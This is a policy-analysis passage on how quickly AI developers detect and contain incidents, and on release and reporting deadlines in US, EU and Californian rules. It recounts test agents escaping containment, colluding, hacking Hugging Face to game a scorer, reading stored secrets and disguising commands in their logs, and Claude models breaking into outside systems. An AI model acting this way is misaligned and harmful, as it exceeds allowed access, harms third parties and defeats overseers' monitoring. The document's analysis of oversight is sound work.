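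Undiscovered flaws also make the average time to discovery look shorter than it is. If half of all flaws surface after three days and the other half after two years, a list compiled one year after a model's launch would contain only the first half and give an average of three days, when the true average is about a year. Most of the models in this record are less than two years old, so the record can't yet include any of their flaws that take two years to surface.

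The date of discovery can depend on what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable's launch, an independent hacker announced a jailbreak that Anthropic said was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. If it was real, it may have come before Amazon's. The UK institute found a partial jailbreak before the model was public, so if that counts, the discovery came before release.

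Software security has better data. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, and estimated that such an exploit stays usable for 6.9 years on average after someone first finds the vulnerability. AI models rarely stay in service that long, so the figure doesn't apply to them, but the method could. To use it, developers would need to record when each flaw entered the product, who reported it and when, and when the fix reached users. Anthropic could start with its reporting channels, since it now invites researchers to report Fable jailbreaks through the bug-reporting service HackerOne and is setting up a team to watch its main channels around the clock.

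## Detecting an incident while it is still going on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion, although OpenAI staff had seen warning signs well before it began. To see where the time went, it helps to divide an incident into four intervals:

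1. From the start to the first signal, such as an automatic alert or a complaint.
2. From the first signal to recognition, when someone with the power to stop the activity understands that it has to stop.
3. From recognition to containment, when the activity can do no more harm.
4. From containment to telling those affected, who may need to change stolen passwords and look for damage.

Detection time is the sum of the first two intervals, and the harm can grow during the first three. The steps don't always come in this order. A cautious company stops a suspicious test before it understands what happened, and it can warn victims before containment is complete.

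### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. It had been measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon METR could not measure robustly. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that customers' versions have and relied on a sealed test environment to prevent harm.

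| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the first compromise of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | 14 before |
| 4 July | An internal service fails under the agents' activity | 7 before |
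| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the service, and switch it off | 6 before |
| 7 July | Testing resumes | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 3 before |
| 11 July | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | 5 after |
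| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |

If the incident began on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came eleven and a half days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 that day and recognised the link to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion by itself six days before the alert, so stopping the tests could only protect OpenAI's own network and any further victims. Agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords, keys and other secrets in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop.

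Going by these dates, the main problem was that OpenAI noticed nothing, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, accordingly describes its monitoring as inadequate. But a timeline starting on 26 June, when agents first took control of the internal service, includes an alert the next day, two weeks before the agents compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI then took eight days to recognise that agents had taken over the service, and 23 days to recognise that they had attacked another company.

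The responders on 27 June did much of their job well. They traced the alert to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff advised against stopping the test, but presumably signs of hacking seemed normal in a test that told agents to hack. Such tests are unusually hard to monitor because the testers hope to see activity that would cause alarm anywhere else.

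Responders had identified the message board ten days before testing resumed on 7 July, but when it resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate that the board existed or why it mattered.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs and got out through a different flaw, which nobody knew about at the time. A pause would have helped if OpenAI had used it to learn how the agents were cooperating and to set up better monitoring. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

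Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while it was going on. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for security managers, explains in an article for the SANS Institute that each early probe was too minor to trigger an escalation.

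Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. That is quick by ordinary standards, but the agents had taken less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to administering several of the company's computing clusters. Most of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said severe alerts would from then on reach a responder within minutes on any day.

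The company also lost time because the first AI models it asked to analyse the attack refused, unable to tell a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself, and did in hours analysis that would usually take days. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help one another. They seem to have attacked Hugging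 Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers.

Many of these agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks were in this group, and that they accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the discussion.

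The review suggests that a timely signal was available even after testing resumed. More than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message on the main board, on the evening of 8 July. The first compromise of Hugging Face came about two days later. Nobody had thought to build an alarm that counted unusual entries in the service, but one could have gone off in time.

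Reading the agents' records afterwards is less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised their actions so that the record showed one command while they ran another. The reviewers found only small trials of this technique, but they couldn't rule out more skilful uses. A monitor should therefore collect its evidence somewhere the agents can't reach.

The review can't settle whether the on-call staff made a reasonable decision, because OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside its scope. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR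 urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving and that it wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved.

### Checking the containment before the test

OpenAI was running this test to find out what safeguards its models needed. A test of dangerous abilities can itself cause the harm it is supposed to help prevent, so it needs an earlier check with its own deadline:

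*start of the containment check + duration + time for repairs < start of the dangerous test*

If the containment check takes five business days and repairs take three, the check has to begin at least eight business days before the test. If the test then takes ten business days and the developer needs five more to act on the result, the check has to begin 23 business days before launch.

The same condition applies whenever a test restarts. OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. It had blocked the routes it knew about, but agents had found another by the next day.

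Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the checks the company now asks of outside testers who use models with reduced hacking safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given impossible tasks look for other ways to succeed.

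A rehearsal like this can find common weaknesses but will probably miss rare ones. If one run in 10,000 ends in an escape, a rehearsal of 100 runs has a 1% chance of revealing one, while a test of 20,000 runs has an 86% chance of producing at least one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Those agents could also do things together that none of them could do alone, which a rehearsal with isolated agents wouldn't reveal.

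A developer therefore needs several independent barriers and someone watching during the test, even if the rehearsal goes well. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

### Comparable incidents

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins by Claude models. The earliest happened in April, about three months before the review. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and had identified all three incidents by the second. The long delay arose because Anthropic had not looked for the evidence, which was in its records all along. Anthropic acknowledges that it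 mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished.

Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to raise the alarm. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. A containment check would probably have prevented all three incidents, because Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open while telling the models they had no internet access.

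There can also be little time to detect an incident. In one of these incidents, a Claude model published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour before the host's security system automatically removed it. In that hour, 15 real computer systems downloaded and ran it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded faster to an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in a hacking test took 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet between 25 and 28 July, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. After a security alert on the morning of 28 July, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a volunteer software maintainer had rejected malicious code from an agent.

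The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, and it admits it hadn't revisited this practice quickly enough as models improved. The activity began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the institute thinks monitoring designed for the test could have caught the agents sooner.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People directed the attack, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The company investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims, and told the public in November. It didn't say when the campaign had started, so outsiders can't calculate how long the attackers went unnoticed.

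| Case | Start to first signal | First signal to recognition | Recognition to containment | Containment to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, counted from 26 June | About 1 day | 8 days for the takeover of the service; 23 for the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI was already stopping the tests | About 1 day |
| Hugging Face's own response | Same day | Not published | 2 days from the first signal | 3 days to the public |
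| Claude's three break-ins | About 3 months for the earliest | 1 day | Anthropic had already stopped the tests | 4 days for the two it reached |
| UK institute | Up to 3 days | Minutes | Within an hour of the alert | A week at most |
| Espionage campaign | Not published | Not published | About 10 days from the first signal | During the investigation; two months to the public |

Ordinary intrusions often last longer. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reported that the intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the organisation found the intruder itself, 26 when an outsider alerted it, and 5 when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. In 57% of cases the victim first heard about the intrusion from someone else.

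OpenAI's eleven and a half days without a useful alert were therefore about normal for a company with an intruder. But Mandiant's cases mostly involved human attackers. Taking 11 days to detect an intruder is much more dangerous when hundreds of agents working in parallel can take over several clusters in half a day.

### Shortening the intervals

Better monitoring detects incidents sooner. OpenAI has expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and says that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to intervene. But OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident, so the incident is a poor test of how well they would detect a different one.

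Automatic stops can remove the delay between detecting an incident and containing it. Anthropic now uses a classifier that looks for attempts to escape from a test. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the computer carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. This is the only remedy here that could have protected the 15 systems that ran Claude's package. It works only if the classifier recognises what the agent is doing, so people still need to handle the cases it misses.

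Those people need the authority to stop a test without first proving that something is wrong. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should hear about a worrying event within 30 minutes. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. Applied to the alert on 19 July, this rule would have stopped the tests by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

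The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when staff knew what had caused the alert but underestimated its importance. For such cases, OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must always escalate, including unauthorised cooperation between agents. It also plans to specify who may approve a restart, which is just as important given the events of 7 July.

Shared contacts between companies let victims hear of an incident sooner and can help both sides recognise it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that three days later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its records. If their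 security teams had compared such details on 17 July, they might have worked out what had happened up to three days sooner.

By then the intrusion was over, but the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network. A directory of security contacts would also have helped Anthropic, which was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published its account.

All of these remedies cause false alarms. If a developer runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will have ten false alarms a day. The developer loses 0.1% of its runs if each false alarm ends a single task, while it loses five hours of testing a day if each one halts all testing for half an hour.

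Automatic stops can also distort the test. A monitor is more likely to flag an agent that hacks skilfully, so if the testers leave out the interrupted runs or count them as failures, the model will look less dangerous than it is. They should review these runs separately.

People who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. With one real incident a month, the staff in this example would see 300 false alarms for every real one. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

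A developer could require two monitors to agree before it stops the whole test. If the monitors' errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from ten a day to one every 100 days. But if each monitor catches 90% of real incidents, the two-monitor rule would catch only 81%. It is therefore better to use that rule only for stopping the whole test, and to let either monitor end a single task.

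Pausing for a false alarm usually does much less harm during an internal test than after launch, because no customers lose their service. Suppose pausing for a day to investigate costs $100,000, and an attack on another company would cause $50 million of harm. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.2% chance of preventing the attack. On 27 June, agents were already using an internal service to get into the rest of the network, so few people could reasonably have put the chance below 0.2%.

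## Writing the deadlines into rules

In most of the cases so far, the developer decided how long to test and whether to wait for the result. Governments have started to set some of these deadlines themselves. To judge whether a rule will make a check arrive in time, it helps to ask:

- Which event starts the clock?
- Which decision does the deadline come before?
- Can anyone stop that decision if the result is bad?
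- Is the time allowed as long as the tests take?

The table gives short answers for three sets of rules on releasing models that applied in December 2026.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Decision the deadline comes before | Who can stop it | Time for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | The developer gives the government access | Release to trusted partners | Officially, only the developer | Up to 30 days, with no minimum |
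| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer plans to offer a model in the EU or change it materially | The launch in the EU, or release of the changed version | The developer; the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | As long as a full assessment takes |
| California's SB 53 | The developer plans a release | The release | Only the developer | Not specified |

### The American executive order

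President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select.

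This deadline is earlier than the public launch, so the government can find a problem before any partner can misuse the model or leak access to it. By then, the developer's own staff may already have been using the model for months.

Any 30-day period includes 20 to 22 business days, ignoring holidays. A test that takes the EU's norm of 20 business days would just fit, but the developer would have at most two business days to act on the result. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gives the government three days also complies. The order doesn't specify whether the test that decides if a model is covered counts toward the 30 days.

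Officially, a developer can launch its model whatever the government finds, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or advance clearance. The legal site Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed either requirement, since it invoked no statute that would allow it to.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

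Two cases in one month make his description plausible, though the White House maintains that companies decide for themselves. Either way, without written rules, a developer doesn't know which findings would lead to a ban, so it can't reserve time to address them.

The framework is secret. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration still hadn't published it on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that a White House office declined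 to produce key documents, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

Uncertainty about whether the framework restricts sharing with foreign governments could affect testing. Four weeks after the White House finished the framework, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute access. The two events may be unrelated, but if the framework does restrict sharing, American developers would lose one of their most experienced outside testers.

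The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, which leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. It acknowledges that adding an assessor would take more time. If the assessor needed five business days of the 30-day window, 15 to 17 business days would remain for everything else.

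There are good reasons to keep the hacking test unpublished and the scheme voluntary. Publishing the test would help developers train their models to do well or badly on it, and a voluntary scheme could start within two months, without waiting for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early access may help the government detect vulnerabilities and ways models could be abused sooner. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

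The timetable can be published even if the test stays secret, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, who can extend it and what happens when it ends. Yet Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* found that the process ran for its first eight weeks without defined timelines or published criteria.

The framework's biggest gap for irreversible decisions is that it leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Developers may therefore face a government review of a model they can switch off, but they face none before publishing a model's weights, which is permanent.

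### The European and Californian release rules

In the EU, the deadlines come from the binding AI Act and the voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026, and most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, to December 2027 or later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

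A developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) then gives it four weeks to settle its safety framework, the document that describes how it will assess and reduce risks. The developer must also settle the framework at least two weeks before launch, and give the Commission's AI Office access within five business days of settling it. The AI Office should therefore have the framework at least a week before launch.

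The developer must finish a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market. If the developer later makes a deliberate change that undermines its case for the model's safety, it must complete a new assessment before releasing that change. Such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer.

The AI Office can receive the results much later. The developer must send its report on the model by launch day, but it can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. For a model launched on Monday 24 November 2025, as Claude Opus 4.5 was, the full report could have arrived on 15 December. The developer would have had its results in time for the launch, but people would have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office received the full report.

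Developers can launch a model without the AI Office's approval, and the office's strongest powers are mostly useful once the model is available. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the office could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These measures are a real threat for a hosted model but come too late for open weights.

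The AI Office also has few staff for this. Its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. So far, enforcement has mostly consisted of questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

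California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies on disclosure. Before releasing a covered model, a developer must publish a report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The statute also allows publication at the moment of release, which gives outsiders no time to object. The state can fine a developer that breaks the rules, but it doesn't review models in advance.

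Unlike the American order, SB 53 covers the decision to use a model internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months. Internal models change faster than that, but the state at least hears about models that the developer never releases.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Incident rules set a different kind of deadline, which starts after something has gone wrong. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, adds a shorter deadline that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

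| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Imminent danger to life | 24 hours |
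| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the EU Code, the deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in an incident. In California it is counted from when the developer discovers the incident, and in New York from when the developer determines that one has occurred. None of these deadlines limits how long the developer can take to detect an incident.

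OpenAI's agents first compromised Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI recognised the connection on 20 July. If the Code's five-day reporting period started on 20 July, a report on 25 July would have been on time, 14 days after the first compromise and 12 days after the attack ended. For Anthropic's earliest break-in, the period would have started about three months after the break-in.

Starting the reporting deadline at discovery is hard to avoid, because developers can't report an incident they don't know about. But it gives a developer with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to look for incidents, for example in police reports, news stories and social media posts. A stricter rule could also set a deadline for investigating alerts, and require developers to report the date of the first alert along with the date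 of discovery. Regulators could then see which companies are slow to recognise incidents after an alert.

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. California counts the loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify unless it meets another part of the definition. The law focuses on catastrophes, which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A rule meant to give early warning should also cover incidents that did little harm but could easily have done much more.

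These reports go to the authorities, which may be slow to pass on the lessons. Californians can't obtain companies' incident reports through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will start issuing its own report on incidents in 2027, so another developer with the same weakness may have to wait months to learn about it from the state.

### What companies require of themselves

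Developers' own frameworks can set deadlines that no law does, including deadlines that fall before a model exists. The main triggers they use for a new evaluation are growth in computing power and the passage of time.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for evaluations whenever a model's effective computing power doubled. "Effective" means that better algorithms count as well as more chips. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 policy set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements.

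If effective computing power grew 64-fold, a developer would evaluate six times with a trigger at every doubling, three times with one at every fourfold increase, and twice with one at every sixfold increase. But a model can also improve through better tools or a little further training, which barely change the computing power. A time trigger catches some of these improvements. When the French nonprofit SaferAI graded companies' frameworks in 2025, it considered how often they required evaluations and looked for both kinds of trigger.

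Neither kind works well if a developer can train a major new version within a week, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1. A three-month trigger might miss several such versions. The EU Code calls for developers to justify their own trigger points, which it says could also depend on the stage of development, who has access to the model and what tools it can use. A sample framework from METR (2025) has separate triggers for light and full evaluations throughout development and use. Tying a check to the moment staff or agents get access is the most useful of these options, because the deadline then falls just before a decision that the check can change.

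Some frameworks now cover internal deployment, though usually only for the most capable systems. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents used only inside the company if they represent a substantial advance in ability. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews in 2025 to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Each company decides whether its own systems are advanced enough to count. OpenAI had such a framework when its agents escaped during testing, so covering internal systems on paper does not guarantee that a check will happen first.

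In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training or releasing a more dangerous model if the required safeguards weren't ready, even if its rivals didn't stop. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It committed instead to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

The tests can be as early and thorough as before, but a bad result no longer leads automatically to a pause. Managers have to decide each time whether to pause, knowing what competitors plan to do, which makes them more likely to overrule a timely check.

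The old commitment was weaker than it looked, though, because the company that made it could remove it, and later did so. Companies can also pause without having promised to. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed one model's pre-training for security reasons. But customers and governments can't rely on a pause that depends on the company's judgement at the time, which is a good reason to put the most important deadlines into law.

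### Assessing the company on a schedule

A rule can avoid short testing windows by not tying every check to a launch. Assessors could examine a whole company at regular intervals, including the models that only its staff use.

METR has moved in this direction. It lists six reports from 2025 on models it tested in partnership with their developers, and only two from 2026. In 2026 it also carried out two wider risk assessments, one in February and March and the other from August to October. It now proposes that developers work with it to produce public evidence on three subjects: incidents inside the company and whether training may be hiding worse misalignment; whether internal agents could get away with serious harm; and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

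*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly argues that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Some rules already do this in part. The EU Code requires developers to review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and California requires annual updates.

Regular assessments suit questions about the company, such as whether its monitors work, because the answer applies to several models. Assessors also face less pressure to finish before a launch. But assessments on fixed dates can miss some models. If assessors visit every six months and examine only the company's best internal model at the time, and the company replaces that model every two months, they would miss two out of every three models.

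A company that gets a clean report in March could train a far more dangerous model in April, so a serious incident, a large jump in ability or a plan to publish weights, for example, needs to trigger an extra assessment between the regular ones. More frequent visits would also help, as would placing assessors inside the company permanently.

The EU Code also requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, is similarly safe to an existing one or is about to have a more capable successor. This deadline will rarely matter at the current pace of releases. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 after 73 days, and the new model required its own assessment anyway. The deadline is more useful for a model that stays in service for years while attackers learn new methods.

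### Fixed waiting periods

The simplest rule would make every developer wait a set number of days between giving testers access and releasing the model. It would be easy to understand and enforce, and managers couldn't shorten the wait as a launch date approached. But any single number of days would be too long or too short for many models.

A 30-day wait will be too long for minor updates. Suppose a developer makes ten updates a year, and only one substantially changes what the model can do. Waiting 30 days for each would add up to 300 days. If the developer instead ran a two-day automated test on every update and waited 30 more days only for the major one, the total would be 50 days. The short test might miss some major changes, so a regulator should also choose a few supposedly minor updates at random for a full review.

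A waiting period should never apply to safety fixes. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o after an update made the model too flattering. If every change had required a 30-day review, users would have had the faulty model for another month.

Thirty days is far too short for the hardest tests. A laboratory trial with novices can take eight months, and even a shorter test may need repeating if the model cheats or a bug affects the checkpoint. If the developer can launch by default when the time runs out, it gains by cooperating slowly, but requiring the regulator's approval first would let an understaffed or hostile regulator block a model indefinitely.

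American merger law offers a way to handle this. Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the authorities and wait 30 days. The authorities can end the wait early if they see no problem. If they ask for more information, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply it. To block the merger after that, the authorities generally have to go to court.

An AI rule could work similarly, with the clock starting when testers get working access to a version close enough to the final model. A regulator could extend the wait for a named test with a stated end date, and would have to give its reasons in writing. This would limit the political favouritism that worries Conner, and the developer would know how long it might have to wait. The regulator would still need enough skilled staff to tell a minor update from a major one.

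How much a developer loses by waiting also depends on whether its rivals have to wait. The White House proposed a 90-day review and cut it to 30 days over concerns about competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A 90-day wait could have used up almost all of the lead that closed models have over open ones. The loss may be smaller, since some rivals learn from a model's output after its release, and the review would delay them too. But trusted partners get a covered model only after the government's review, so a longer review also delays defenders who want to use the model to fix their software.

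A law that binds all American developers removes much of the disadvantage that Anthropic feared from pausing alone, though it doesn't bind Chinese companies offering their models elsewhere. The EU's rules come closer to covering every competitor, because they apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. But a developer could still launch in other countries first and finish its European assessment later, before the European launch. An attacker elsewhere could then use the model against European customers while they wait for it.
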